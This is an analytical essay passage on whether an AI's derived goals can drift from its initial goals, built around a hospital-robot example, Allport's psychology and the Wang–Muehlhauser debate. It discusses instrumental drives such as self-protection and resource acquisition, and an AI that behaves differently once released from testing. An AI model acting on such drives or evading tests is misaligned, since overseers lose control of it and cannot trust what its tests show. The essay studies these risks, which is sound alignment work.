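Suppose instead that the hospital never installed the tubes, and the robot still carries ammonia samples. It has two more initial goals, to keep vaccines cold and to keep puddings cold, which also require ice. When the ice is running low, a nurse hands the robot an urgent sample that must reach the laboratory within fifteen minutes. There is enough ice for this delivery, and the robot knows that a trip to the ice machine takes twenty minutes, but it goes for ice first.

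The robot has no false belief here, and A is still one of its goals, with the same desire-value as before. B outranks A because several goals support it, as was the case with driving at top speed in the earlier example. The robot's values haven't changed, and by its own measure of what is desirable, it hasn't made a mistake. If the designer wanted urgent samples to come first, the design is at fault.

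More learning wouldn't reliably fix this. The robot might discover a faster way to get ice, but it might also discover more uses for ice, and each use would add to B's support.

According to Muraven, people similarly tend to choose actions that serve several goals at once. For example, they may study in a group, which serves both learning and friendship, even though they might learn more alone. They do this less often when someone draws their attention to one of the goals.

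B could also outrank A for other reasons. The robot might have mistakenly counted the same evidence twice, or its values might have changed so that it wanted ice for its own sake. Someone who only saw it head for the ice machine couldn't tell which had happened.

### Contradiction, conflict and competition

Wang says that derived goals may not be "logically" consistent with initial ones, but goals can conflict in several ways. Strictly speaking, two goals are logically inconsistent only if nothing could satisfy both. A robot would have such goals if it had to keep its box full of ice and empty at the same time.

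The goals of carrying ice and delivering samples fit for testing don't contradict each other, and with ammonia samples the robot can achieve both. With potassium samples they conflict *causally*, because cold makes the blood unfit for the test. A program that checked every new goal for contradictions with the initial ones would approve carrying ice. To detect the problem, it would also need the information that cold spoils potassium tests, which the robot lacks. Wang's claim therefore makes most sense if "consistent" means consistent given all the facts, which a system under AIKR never has.

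Unrelated goals can also interfere with each other. *A General Theory of Intelligence* points out that when a system with limited resources works on one goal, it has less time and memory for the others. The trip for ice and the urgent sample compete for the robot's time. A second robot would solve that problem, but it wouldn't save the potassium samples, because it would put them on ice too.

Wang adds that achieving one goal can change the memory in which the system processes another, making the other easier or harder to achieve. After a morning of tasks involving ice, the robot might recall ice more readily when the nurse hands it a sample. More computing power could reduce this kind of competition, and better knowledge could reveal causal conflicts in time to avoid them. But neither will help if people tell the robot to keep the same box both full and empty, and someone will have to give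 up one of the goals.

### Harm without inconsistent goals

Sometimes a system does harm even though all its goals agree. Suppose the samples need ice, the robot keeps its box full, and the laboratory gets everything on time. But the box leaks, and a porter slips on the wet floor. The ice served A, and the puddle didn't conflict with any of the robot's other goals. The robot did harm because it didn't know about the leak or what a wet floor could do.

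This isn't a case of goal inconsistency, because a simple cart that follows a painted line and derives no goals could leave the same puddle. Wang's remark that benign goals can have "evil" consequences covers both kinds of harm, but an accident alone doesn't show that a machine's derived goals have parted from its initial ones. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had already allowed for such accidents by promising nothing about outcomes.

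The distinction between the two depends partly on which initial goals the designer thought to include. If the robot also had the initial goal of keeping people safe, the puddle would put the ice in causal conflict with that goal. The derived goal would still serve its parent goal but defeat another initial goal, and the robot wouldn't know about the conflict.

### Goal alienation

Wang calls it *goal alienation* when a derived goal becomes an end in itself. A system first pursues B as a means to A, but later pursues B for its own sake, even though B no longer has much to do with A or even prevents it. The logical connection between the two goals is then, in Wang's words, "merely historical". The robot that knowingly fetches ice for samples it no longer carries has an alienated goal, but the robot that spoils potassium samples doesn't, because it still wants the ice only for the samples.

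An ordinary computer program avoids this problem. When it needs an intermediate result, it calls a subroutine, a smaller program that does one job. The subroutine runs only as part of the program that called it and doesn't outlast that program. NARS instead processes a derived goal independently, so the derived goal can remain after its parent goal is gone.

Independence and alienation are therefore separate steps. The ice goal becomes independent as soon as NARS starts processing it alongside A, but it may go on serving A for years. It becomes alienated only if the robot keeps pursuing it for its own sake after it has stopped serving A. Wang traces the first step to the idea of "functional autonomy" in psychology.

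### The sailor who became a banker

Gordon Allport, a Harvard psychologist who studied personality, wrote *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) when many psychologists explained every adult motive by a few inborn ones. William McDougall, for example, held that the same parental instinct drove a mother, a kindly philanthropist and an enthusiastic collector of ornaments. Psychoanalysts traced a vast number of interests back to sex. Allport objected that such short lists can't account for the variety of things people want. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree grows from a seed that has long since stopped feeding it.

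In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker who no longer needs the wages, but he still longs for the sea. In another, a young mother looks after an unwanted child only because she fears the law and her neighbours' disapproval. She comes to love the child, and years later she stands by him even though he has become a criminal and drains her money and strength.

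The banker's love of the sea has outlived its original purpose without harming it. In other examples, the derived goal works against the original one. Allport describes a good workman who can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when his high standards cost him money. A businessman who has been financially secure for years keeps working on his plans until he ruins his health, and sometimes falls back into poverty. If he first worked to escape poverty, his derived goal has then defeated his initial one.

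These stories assume that the old motive has gone, which is the very point that Allport's critics dispute. The experiments he cites give more control over the original motive:

- Rats that would learn a task only when hungry often went on performing it when they were full.
- Rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a time, even after they had learned a shorter one.
- An experimenter put collodion, a sticky liquid, on rats' ears, and the rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, the irritation had gone but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements.

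In each case, an activity continued after its original reason had disappeared or a better way had become available. Allport acknowledges that the ear experiment didn't show whether the habit was permanent. It also didn't show that the rats wanted to clean their ears in the way the banker wants to go to sea, because an animal can repeat a movement out of habit without pursuing any goal. His examples of interrupted tasks come closer to showing a goal, because people interrupted by an experimenter often went back to the task, even against considerable opposition.

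### Whether old needs still drive new motives

Allport expected two groups to object. Behaviourists, who explained behaviour by learned responses to stimuli, could say that the old responses were still active. For example, an angler who has always fished on sunny June days may feel like fishing whenever the weather in the city reminds him of them. Allport replied that this explanation leaves people's interests mostly to chance. In his view, people with a strong interest notice and remember whatever relates to it, as art lovers do when they read a newspaper, rather than waiting for a stimulus to set it off.

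McDougall raised the harder question of why, if practising a means can turn it into an end, people don't develop a passion for walking or getting dressed, which they practise every day. Allport partly accepted this objection and revised his principle. He argued that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it, so small children may practise walking or dressing for its own sake until they can do it easily. In his view, science, art and love last as motives because nobody ever completes them.

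Wang holds that a system under AIKR never fully achieves a goal. If Allport is right that incomplete goals are the ones that become independent, nearly any goal such a system derives could become independent.

The philosopher Peter Bertocci raised another difficulty in the *Psychological Review* in 1940. If adult motives are independent of the ones they came from, what makes someone the same person from childhood to old age? Allport replied in the same issue. The two became friends and argued about the question until Allport's death in 1967, without reaching agreement. *The Role of Self-Experience in Personality Theory* (Connelly, 1973) identifies this question as a central issue in the dispute.

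In his reply to Bertocci, Allport considered it reasonable to take a motive at face value unless someone could show that an instinct or a childhood fixation still sustained it, and he said such proof was rare. But a lack of proof doesn't show that the old motive is gone.

Allport later distinguished two kinds of autonomy. Connelly explains that *perseverative* autonomy covers behavior such as addictions and routines, which sustain themselves for a time through fairly simple mechanisms in the nervous system. *Propriate* autonomy covers the interests and values that make up a person's self-image and way of life. Allport thought it the more important kind, though he admitted that it rested on philosophical assumptions about human nature. He also listed motives that weren't autonomous, including habits and some neuroses, although he had used both as evidence of autonomy in 1937.

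He never found a simple test for autonomy. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020), in an encyclopedia entry, quote his 1961 definition, under which an acquired motive is autonomous if it involves a different kind of tension from the one it grew out of. In practice, according to Connelly, he looked at whether a motive was directed at new goals, and he accepted that autonomy had many degrees. New goals are weak evidence of autonomy, because a new goal may be a new means to an old end. If the banker buys a yacht, he may love the sea, or he may want the admiration he once sought by becoming an officer.

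Other psychologists continued to hold that old needs drive later motives. According to *Human Motivation*, a survey article, Brown argued in 1961 that all social motives rest on basic bodily drives, which learning has built up into more complex ones. Muraven takes the milder view that a few deep goals at the top of a hierarchy produce the rest. On this view, an adult who takes up a hobby still follows the desire for competence that makes a baby explore, even if the connection is hard to see. Muraven points out that researchers have found similar motives in infants, which suggests that the motives appear early but doesn't show that the hobby still depends on them.

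The question is hard to settle in people because nobody can remove a man's need to earn a living without changing anything else about him. With a machine, an engineer could delete A and see what happened to B. In NARS, B could survive because the design treats it as an independent goal. This would be true even if Allport's critics were right about people. But their being right would weaken Wang's case for extending Allport's idea to all intelligent systems, and therefore his view that alienation is inevitable.

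Even if the critics are right, a derived motive can still outweigh an older need. A climber may climb only to satisfy his desire for competence, and still risk his life doing it. His desire to climb then outweighs his desire for safety, even though climbing has never become independent of its parent goal.

### Why Wang wants to keep alienation

Wang doesn't consider alienation a defect to remove. *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives several practical reasons for letting a derived goal outlast its parent. Tracking where every goal came from takes time and memory. The parent may be dormant and become active again later, or other goals may need what the derived goal achieves. And because the system's knowledge is limited, it can't reliably tell from the state of the parent whether the derived goal is still worth pursuing.

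Suppose the hospital's tubes break down on Friday and the staff ask the robot to carry samples again. If it has kept its box full of ice, it can set off immediately. Whether that makes up for the ice it wasted on the other days depends on how often the tubes fail, which the robot may have no way to know in advance.

Wang also points to the benefits of alienation for people. They enjoy music, art and games for their own sake, although these activities were probably once means to something else. Many of the most successful scientists, artists and athletes love the activity more than the money or fame it brings. Wang suggests that all the motives that distinguish humans from other animals have moved far from their biological roots. Allport likewise believed that children start out completely selfish and would remain so if their motives couldn't really change.

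The practical reasons and the human examples support different conclusions. When the robot keeps ice ready in case the samples return, the derived goal may still serve the initial one in the long run. Music need not help people survive or reproduce. People consider the love of music a gain because they already love music, so they judge the change by the values it produced.

The same process can also produce unwelcome motives. Allport counts phobias among them and cites the writer William Ellery Leonard, who remained afraid even after tracing his intense fear to a fright from a locomotive. Wang compares a machine's designer to biology, since each supplies the first goals. A machine might come to value something as remote from its initial goals as music is from survival, and its designer would have no particular reason to like it.

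## Whether the argument establishes that no guarantee is possible

Wang doesn't set out the argument for his claim as a list of steps, but his writings supply six premises:

1. A general intelligence works with insufficient knowledge and resources.
2. Its beliefs are therefore summaries of its experience, and new experience can overturn any of them.
3. It derives its goals through such beliefs.
4. It can't keep a full record of how it derived them.
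5. When two goals conflict, it follows the one it desires more at that moment, whether or not that goal is initial.
6. A system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with its initial ones would not be intelligent.

He concludes that nobody can guarantee that a general intelligence's derived goals will be consistent with its initial goals, or that the initial goals will override the derived ones when they conflict.

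The premises about beliefs explain how a derived goal can undermine the goal it was meant to serve, and those about records and desire explain how an initial goal can be outweighed by a derived one. The premise about proof is Wang's answer to a designer who hopes to avoid both problems by letting the system derive only safe goals.

A guarantee of consistency would have to cover every course of experience the system might have and every goal it might derive, so one possible course of experience in which it derives a goal that conflicts with an initial goal is enough to rule the guarantee out. Wang's denial of a guarantee is therefore a modest claim, though readers have taken it for a stronger one. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang writes that an AGI "should" maintain a goal structure with certain properties, and remarks that nothing guarantees the consistency of its derived goals.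 A reader of a forum post about the paper asked whether he meant that any practical way of deriving goals must produce inconsistencies, or that inconsistencies are a good thing. His wording commits him to neither. He recommends that a system have many separate goals, and accepts that they may be inconsistent as a result.

### Whether a more capable system escapes the problem

In his last substantial letter to Wang, Muehlhauser accepted that people can't predict exactly what an AGI will do, even if they know its final goals. But he argued that the more knowledge and resources an AGI has, the more confident people can be that its actions will achieve those goals. For example, if a superintelligent machine's only goal were to finish Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, people could be fairly sure it would succeed. Their correspondence ended the next day, and Wang didn't answer this point.

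The example suits Muehlhauser because the game's levels never change, so a machine that has mastered them won't meet anything new. A machine that has to serve people will meet new problems. Wang argues in the 2012 paper that a general-purpose system by definition has to handle problems for which its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Insufficient here means less than the system's tasks require, and those requirements can grow as the system learns. For example, once the hospital robot has learned everything about its ward, the managers may put it in charge of deliveries for the whole city.

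An invented example shows how both men could be right. Suppose one in 100 of the robot's derived goals works against an initial goal, and the robot derives 1,000 goals a day. It then derives ten bad goals a day. If it becomes ten times more reliable but derives a hundred times as many goals, it derives 100 bad goals a day. People can then be more confident about each goal, even though the number of bad goals has risen.

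More capability can therefore reduce the insufficiency for any fixed set of tasks, but openness prevents it from disappearing. Similarly, more evidence brings the confidence of a NARS belief closer to 1, but it never reaches 1. Any remaining insufficiency is enough for Wang to deny a guarantee. But this leaves open whether the remaining risk is large or tiny, and neither man estimated it.

### Whether fallible beliefs make for fallible goals

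Some derivations don't depend on beliefs about the world. If the robot has to deliver meals to the third and fourth floors, it can derive the goal of delivering meals to the third floor by logic alone. But logic isn't enough for it to work out how to get there. It also has to know what a lift does, and it learned that from experience.

Even a well-supported belief of this kind is usually incomplete. Wang and Hammer point out that a belief about an operation needn't list everything the operation requires or causes. The robot may have excellent evidence that ice keeps ammonia samples fit for testing, but that belief contains nothing about wet floors. NARS also judges each belief by its own evidence, so contradictions between its beliefs can go undetected. It might believe that B serves A, hold several other beliefs that together imply B prevents A, and act on B before drawing that conclusion.

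The premises about beliefs therefore seem sound, but they may prove less than Wang wants. When Muehlhauser published the letters on LessWrong, a web forum whose members often discuss the risks of AI, one reader accused Wang of confusing false beliefs with bad goals. The reader granted that any AI may choose misguided means and that nobody can prevent this, but said the purpose of Friendly AI was to stop a machine from wanting the wrong things. The reader doubted that a machine that wanted the best for people, and clearly understood what that was, would cause many disasters by accident.

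This is a little unfair to Wang, who had treated the two problems separately. In his letter of 10 April he gave three reasons for doubting that Friendly AI could work: a system's goals change with its experience, people are unlikely to agree on which goals to give it, and even a system with agreed and enforced goals can do damage through ignorance. Accidents can also be serious. If a patient gets the wrong treatment because the robot chilled a potassium sample, the harm is the same even if the robot's goals were good.

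Still, the reader was right that false beliefs show only that a machine might make mistakes that better information would correct. To show that it might come to want something else, Wang has to rely on his claims about forgetting and desire.

### Whether a partial record would be enough

In the 2012 paper, Wang writes that a system can't keep a complete record of how it derived its goals. He makes a weaker claim in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, where he calls it "very inefficient, if not impossible" to always remember these relations and consider them whenever the system works on a goal. Doing so may still be worthwhile despite the inefficiency.

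A complete record would indeed be large, since it would have to include every step the system had ever taken, even for goals it had deleted long ago. But a useful record could be much smaller. The hospital robot in the earlier example had four initial goals, which concerned patients' sleep, medicines, meals and blood samples. It could attach four yes-or-no marks to each derived goal to show which initial goals had contributed to it. For a million derived goals, the marks would take up four million bits, or half a megabyte. If the staff told the robot to stop carrying blood, it could search for goals marked only for blood samples and reconsider them.

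Wang would probably reply that the robot may need the ice again. That is a good reason not to delete the derived goal automatically, but it isn't a reason against reconsidering it.

The marks wouldn't show how much each initial goal had contributed, and searching them would take time that the robot might need for something urgent. They also wouldn't reveal a false belief. A robot that wrongly believes potassium samples should be kept on ice could have an accurate record that it fetches the ice for the samples. A partial record could still help with derived goals that persist after the goals they came from are gone. But even a complete record couldn't guarantee that a derived goal serves the goal it came from.

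### Whether desire has to settle conflicts

Wang and Hammer present NARS, which settles conflicts by desire, as an example to show that a system can make decisions without the usual assumptions of decision theory. One example is enough to show that deciding this way is possible, but not that every intelligent system must do so.

Limited resources don't force this choice either. Marking a goal as initial takes a single bit, and a rule that favours marked goals is as quick to apply as a comparison of two desire-values. One reader of Muehlhauser and Wang asked Wang to explain exactly why an AI can't have a fixed goal architecture. Another observed that no education could make people as self-sacrificing as worker ants, because people would keep some instinct for self-preservation, and that a designer could fix a machine's attitudes more firmly than that. A third said that human goals may be unusually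 changeable because the brain is a messy design, with reasoning on top of older systems for learning behaviour and associations. If so, changes in people's goals are weak evidence about machines.

Wang answers in the letters that an AGI must be adaptive, so the goals it actively pursues will keep changing. This premise does not hold for all intelligent systems, because a system can change its means while keeping a fixed rule about which end comes first. NARS itself constantly changes its beliefs while its inference rules stay the same.

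A rule that initial goals override derived ones can't settle every conflict. When the hospital robot chose between driving fast and driving slowly, both options were derived goals that served initial goals. To settle that conflict, the designer would have to rank the initial goals, for example by putting patients' safety above everything else.

A strict ranking creates another problem, because Wang holds that a system under AIKR never achieves a goal completely. The robot could always inspect one more corridor for wet floors, so it would never deliver the meals. To avoid this, the designer could define a level of safety that counts as enough. But then safety no longer comes first in every case, and the robot must rely on fallible beliefs to judge whether the wards are safe enough. Wang rejects the idea that an intelligent system satisfies its goals "level by level", as people are supposed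 to do in Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, from food and safety up to self-fulfilment. He argues that the combined effect of many events determines which goal is dominant at any moment.

A designer willing to accept worse results on other goals could guarantee that a chosen initial goal takes priority in every conflict the system recognises, but nobody could guarantee that the system would recognise them all.

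### Whether a provably safe system must be unintelligent

Wang argues that a system cannot both be intelligent and derive only provably consistent goals. In his letter of 12 April, he said that if people fixed a system's goals, knowledge, resources and everything else that affects its behaviour, they might get guaranteed safety, but they would have an ordinary computer.

That may be true of a system in which everything is fixed, but it doesn't follow that a system with some fixed or proven parts is unintelligent. A designer also has options between proving everything and proving nothing.

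One is to prove only what matters most. Engineers could build the hospital robot so that its program can't send the signal that unlocks the medicine cupboard until a nurse has entered a code. They could prove this about the program without knowing anything about the ward, and the robot could still learn about everything else. Wang's own view allows such a proof. He told Muehlhauser that theorems can be proved correct but conclusions about the world can't, and a statement about which signals a program can send is a theorem.

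The proof would cover the signal but not what happens afterwards. The lock might be broken, or the robot might give the nurse a bad reason to enter the code. The engineers would also need to know in advance which actions were dangerous. They would think of the medicine cupboard, but probably not of the ice machine. If they let the robot decide which of its derived goals needed a proof, it would have to rely on its beliefs, which might be wrong. Selective proof can therefore protect people only from the dangers they foresee, and an open system also meets others.

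Another option is to accept a stated rate of error. Suppose the hospital would tolerate a serious conflict with an initial goal in one derived goal out of 1,000. If the engineers test *n* derived goals and find no such conflict, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000 once

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≥ 2,995.

A rate of one in a million would require about three million tests without a failure. A computer might run that many in simulation. But the calculation assumes that the tested goals are a fair sample of those the robot will derive later, and openness means they may not be.

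LessWrong readers argued about testing by comparing an AI to a Boeing 747. One remarked that very few of the possible arrangements of a 747's parts would make a working aircraft, and that its builders tested it extensively before risking hundreds of lives. Another replied that a 747 isn't clever enough to behave differently when it has passengers, but an AI might behave differently once people released it from the test. The hospital robot could mislead its testers without being clever, because it would pass every time if they tried it only on a ward of liver patients, whose blood does need ice.

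Wang therefore presents a false choice. Engineers could prove some properties of a system and measure others, and the system could still learn from experience. But neither kind of evidence would prove that all its derived goals will be consistent with its initial goals outside the tests. Wang is right on that narrower point, which follows from his claims about knowledge and does not depend on any claim about what counts as intelligence.

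### From unknown consequences to unstable goals

In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang objected to Yudkowsky that a system can't be sure what its actions will lead to. He doesn't give enough support for the step from uncertainty about consequences to uncertainty about goals. A ship's captain who can't predict the weather can still know that nobody has changed the destination in her orders.

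A program might know little about the world and still contain a goal that none of its instructions can overwrite. Wang's doubt extends to changes the program makes to its own code, but some results of those changes are facts about the code, which the program can read in full. It could accept only changes that came with a proof that the stored goal would remain. Its ignorance about the world wouldn't make such proofs impossible. However, the program would have to refuse many useful changes for lack of a proof, and a hardware fault could still corrupt its memory.

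The step is easier to defend in NARS, where desires are beliefs about consequences. A new belief can therefore directly change the system's desires, and uncertainty about the world becomes uncertainty about goals. This needn't be true of a design that stores its final goals separately from its beliefs.

But a separate store may protect less than it seems to. Suppose the robot has the goal of keeping patients comfortable, and nothing can erase those words from its memory. The robot learned what comfort is from experience, and further experience may change its definition. A reader of the forum post on the 2012 paper objected to Wang's claim that some goals are vaguely specified, arguing that a goal with a formal definition is perfectly precise and only people's descriptions of it are vague. That is true of a goal such as keeping the battery above 20%. But the robot may have one precise definition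 of comfort in January and a different, equally precise one in June. An engineer could prove that the wording of the goal was stable and still not know what the robot would be aiming at in June.

Wang also expects instability because goals change with experience, but "goals" could mean either final or instrumental goals. A LessWrong reader described someone who applies for a PhD, finds that he doesn't enjoy it, and leaves to practise and teach surfing. His plans have changed, but he may have wanted to be happy all along. Muehlhauser had already accepted that instrumental goals change in this way. Wang would need a further argument to show that final goals must change too, because people can take up new pursuits without changing their final goals.

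### From no guarantee to likely failure

Wang told Muehlhauser that there will be no way to design a "safe AI", just as nobody can require parents to give birth only to a "safe baby" who will never become a criminal. The comparison illustrates the lack of a guarantee, but it also shows that the risk may still be low, since very few children grow up to murder someone even though no parent can be certain that theirs won't.

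The readers of Muehlhauser and Wang disagreed about how reassuring this was. One thought that people were terrible at educating children, who routinely grow up to be awful. Another answered that children on average grow up to be average people, and that an AI as good as the average person would be good enough. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with far more than human power. The first two were discussing how often failures happen and the third how much harm a failure would do, and we can't infer either from the lack of a guarantee.

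The case for expecting at least one failure is stronger than the comparison with children suggests, because a machine may derive a great many goals. Suppose that each derived goal has a one-in-a-million chance of conflicting seriously with an initial goal, and that the hospital robot derives 1,000 goals a day. If the chances are independent and don't change, the probability of at least one such conflict is

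1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^365,000 ≈ 0.31 in a year, and about 0.97 in ten years.

Over a long enough life, then, even a very reliable system will probably derive a goal that conflicts with its initial ones. But one bad goal among 3.65 million doesn't mean the system as a whole works against its purpose. The robot might detect the conflict before acting, or someone might stop it.

Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* also describes a tendency that could restrain such goals. A system rewards promising and coherent goals and penalises exhausting and deviating ones. In the long run, it may settle into a fairly stable set of goals, which forms part of its personality and would make its behaviour more predictable. This wouldn't necessarily keep the system close to its initial goals, though, because derived goals can be consistent with one another and have little to do with the initial ones.

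Wang sometimes goes beyond saying that consistency cannot be guaranteed and calls goal alienation "inevitable" in any truly intelligent system. The independence of derived goals shows how alienation can happen, but to show that it must, he would also need to know how often derived goals stop being useful and how often the system drops them when they do.

There is a better argument that one particular kind of departure is likely. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro claimed that almost any AGI would derive certain "basic drives", such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, whatever goals people gave it. Wang agrees in the 2012 paper that a system will very likely derive such goals, but he considers this account incomplete. People also have goals that would be dangerous if they pursued them at all costs, and their other goals restrain them. He recommends preventing such a goal from becoming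 dominant rather than preventing the system from forming it.

The arithmetic of NARS suggests that this would be difficult, because resources are useful for nearly every goal. Suppose a system has ten initial goals, each with a desire-value of (1.0, 0.9), and believes with a truth-value of (1.0, 0.9) that more resources would serve each one. If the evidence is independent, the goal of acquiring resources gets 42.6 units of positive evidence and an expectation of 0.989, compared with 0.95 for each initial goal. If an eleventh initial goal opposed acquiring resources as strongly as each of the others supported it, the expectation for acquiring resources would fall only to 0.90.

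This gives some derived goals an advantage from the start, so a system's departures from its initial goals needn't be random errors. The advantage doesn't depend on ignorance, since a system that knew more would see even more clearly how useful resources are. But the system wouldn't necessarily pursue resources at all costs, because it might learn that doing so harmed several of its goals at once.

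### The argument that survives

Wang can give up several of his premises and keep an important part of his conclusion. The strongest version of the argument is shorter than his:

1. People will use a general-purpose machine in situations that neither they nor the machine foresaw.
2. In those situations, it will choose its means through beliefs based on earlier experience, and some of these may be false or leave out something important.
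3. It can't check every means against every initial goal before it has to act.
4. A rule that gives initial goals priority works only on the conflicts that the machine recognises.

It follows that nobody can guarantee, just by choosing the machine's initial goals, that all the goals it derives will serve them.

This version doesn't depend on how NARS weighs desires or on whether a machine forgets where its goals came from. It applies even to a machine whose final goals never change. It doesn't rule out proving that the machine will never take certain actions, or measuring how often its derived goals go wrong. It gives no reason to think that they will usually go wrong.

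The conclusion is modest but not trivial, although a critic might object that nobody can strictly guarantee that a bridge will stand either. Bridge engineers decide in advance what loads the bridge has to carry, and they can calculate whether it will carry them. The designers of a general-purpose machine cannot do the same for all its goals, because it sets itself new ones after they have finished their work, including some that none of them had thought of.

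## Designs that keep derived goals dependent on their parents

NARS treats a derived goal as independent of its parent, so the hospital robot could keep filling its box with ice even after the samples began travelling by tube. Other researchers have designed systems in which a derived goal depends on its parent. Such a robot would have the goal of getting ice only while it still had the goal of delivering the samples and still believed that ice helped.

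The designs are easier to compare on a simpler errand, in which the robot has to put clean blankets in a storeroom. It believes the door is locked, so it derives the goal of opening the door, and from that the goal of fetching the key from the porter's desk. On the way, it passes the storeroom and sees that the door is already open. Under some designs the robot would turn back, while under others it would continue to the desk.

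### Borrowed desirability

Yudkowsky (2001) described a "causal goal system" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The system wants its top-level goal, the "supergoal", for its own sake. Everything else it wants is a subgoal. If A is desirable and the system predicts that B will lead to A, then B inherits desirability from A, but only as long as A stays desirable and the system still predicts that B will lead to it.

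A goal system is cleanly causal if we can describe it completely in terms of supergoals, beliefs and decisions. In such a system, a subgoal is just a belief that some outcome leads to the supergoal, and that outcome is desirable to the extent that it does.

In Yudkowsky's numerical example, doing A scores 23.75 and not doing it scores 8.94, so A is worth the difference, 14.81. An event E that has an 83% chance of leading to A is worth 83% of that, or 12.29. Then one of A's expected results becomes less valuable, and A's score drops to 19. The difference falls to 10.06 and the value of E to 8.35, although the system has learned nothing new about E.

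The key works the same way. Suppose getting the blankets into the storeroom is worth 100, and the robot thinks it has a 90% chance of getting in with the key and no chance without it. The key is then worth 90. Once the robot sees the open door, it expects to get in with or without the key, so the key is worth nothing and the robot turns back.

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the only supergoal, and it never has to overrule a subgoal because a candidate goal that doesn't lead to Friendliness has no desirability. He also notes that desirability shouldn't pass automatically from a goal to the subgoals below it. Suppose an emergency key opens a door, and an open door normally lets a robot deliver blankets, but using the key sets off an alarm that closes the corridor to robots. A good reasoner would see that using the key won't get the blankets delivered, and would give it no desirability.

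He contrasts this with a system in which desirability spreads by association and then persists independently of its source. If such a system valued loud noises and noticed that lightning accompanied thunder, it might come to value bright flashes too. It would then flash its own monitor, even though no noise followed.

### When an agent may let go

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque set out to explain why a sensible agent sticks to its goals rather than constantly reconsidering them. This required specifying when the agent can drop a goal, which they did by defining an intention as a kind of *persistent goal*.

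A persistent goal can be relative to a reason. In a slightly different version of the definition, which Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give, an agent x has a persistent goal p relative to q when

(BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)] (GOAL x ◇p))

Here ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "from now on". In words, the agent believes that p is false but wants it to become true. It keeps wanting this at least until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

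For a derived goal, q can be the statement that the agent has the parent goal. The robot wants the key relative to its goal of opening the door. When it sees that the door is open, it no longer has that goal, so q is false and the robot can stop pursuing the key. Levesque and colleagues describe the same effect in a longer chain of goals, where achieving any goal frees the agent from those below it.

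But the definition only sets the earliest moment at which the robot may stop wanting the key. It doesn't require the robot to stop, so a designer who wants the key goal to disappear has to add a rule for that.

*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) restates a version without q, in which the agent drops a goal only if it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will. The robot would walk past the open door and collect the key. The agent language GOAL is even stricter by default. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* explains that GOAL agents drop a goal only when they believe they have achieved it, unless the programmer includes a special "drop" action. If the porter had thrown the key into the sea, a GOAL agent without that action would still have the goal of collecting it.

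Much therefore depends on q, which the theory does not specify. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) criticises Cohen and Levesque for not analysing the "other reasons" for which an agent might abandon a goal. If the robot also needs the key to lock up at night, but its designer recorded only the blankets as the reason, it will abandon the goal of having the key too soon.

The theory also assumes more than Wang would allow. Levesque and colleagues accept that an agent's beliefs may be incomplete or wrong, that its goals change and that its actions can fail. But they assume that it has perfect insight into its own beliefs and goals, and that these are all consistent with one another. In logics of this type, an agent also believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which Creel and colleagues acknowledge is still a problem in their own version. A system under AIKR can know that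 the door is open and that it wanted the key only for the door, but not yet have concluded that it no longer needs the key.

Creel and his colleagues were responding to several objections by Munindar Singh, including one about repeated actions. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes it hasn't achieved that goal, so an agent that has just chopped at a tree can't form the goal of having just chopped at it, and its second chop would never be intentional. They answered that an agent should intend an action only for the outcome it is supposed to bring about. A lumberjack wants a deeper cut each time, so each chop has its own purpose. A robot built on this principle could fetch the key twice in a row, but only if it expected something different from the second trip.

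### Recording the reasons

A *truth maintenance system* is a program that records the reasons for another program's beliefs. Jon Doyle, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described one in 1979 in *A Truth Maintenance System*. Each belief has one or more justifications, and each justification lists other beliefs that must be present and, in some cases, beliefs that must be absent. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" otherwise. When a belief's status changes, the program follows the recorded links and updates every belief that depends on it.

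Doyle designed this mainly for beliefs, but the same bookkeeping works for goals. The robot could record that it wants the key because it wants the door open, believes the key opens the door, and doesn't believe the door is already open. When it sees that the door is open, this justification fails and the robot stops wanting the key. If it also needed the key to lock up at night, that would be a second justification, and it would still want the key.

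Two features of Doyle's program matter for the dispute with Wang. It keeps a record of beliefs it no longer holds, along with their justifications, and it can restore those beliefs without new reasoning. If the storeroom door locks, for example, the goal of getting the key can come back.

The program also rejects circular support. Suppose the robot has a goal to charge its battery so that it can reach the key, and a goal to get the key because the charger is behind the locked door. If someone cancels the blankets, each of these goals still has the other as a parent. A robot that checked only for a surviving parent could pursue both indefinitely. Doyle's program would withdraw both, because neither has support from outside the circle.

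### An agent without subgoals

The purest form of dependence has no derived goals at all. An *expected-utility agent* simply follows standard decision theory and picks the action with the highest expected score. Yudkowsky writes the score of an outcome as a sum over the supergoals. For an action a, this gives

U(a) = Σ P(w | a) × [d₁f₁(w) + d₂f₂(w) + …]

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes w, dᵢ is the desirability of supergoal i, and fᵢ(w) is the degree to which w fulfils it. As he points out, subgoals appear nowhere in the formula.

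Suppose storing the blankets scores 100 and each minute spent on a detour subtracts 1. Fetching the key takes ten minutes. While the robot believes the door is locked, fetching the key scores 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 and going straight to the storeroom scores 0. Once it sees that the door is open, fetching the key first scores 90 and going straight in scores 100. Fetching the key was only a step in the robot's earlier plan, so the robot has no separate key goal to drop when a better plan becomes available.

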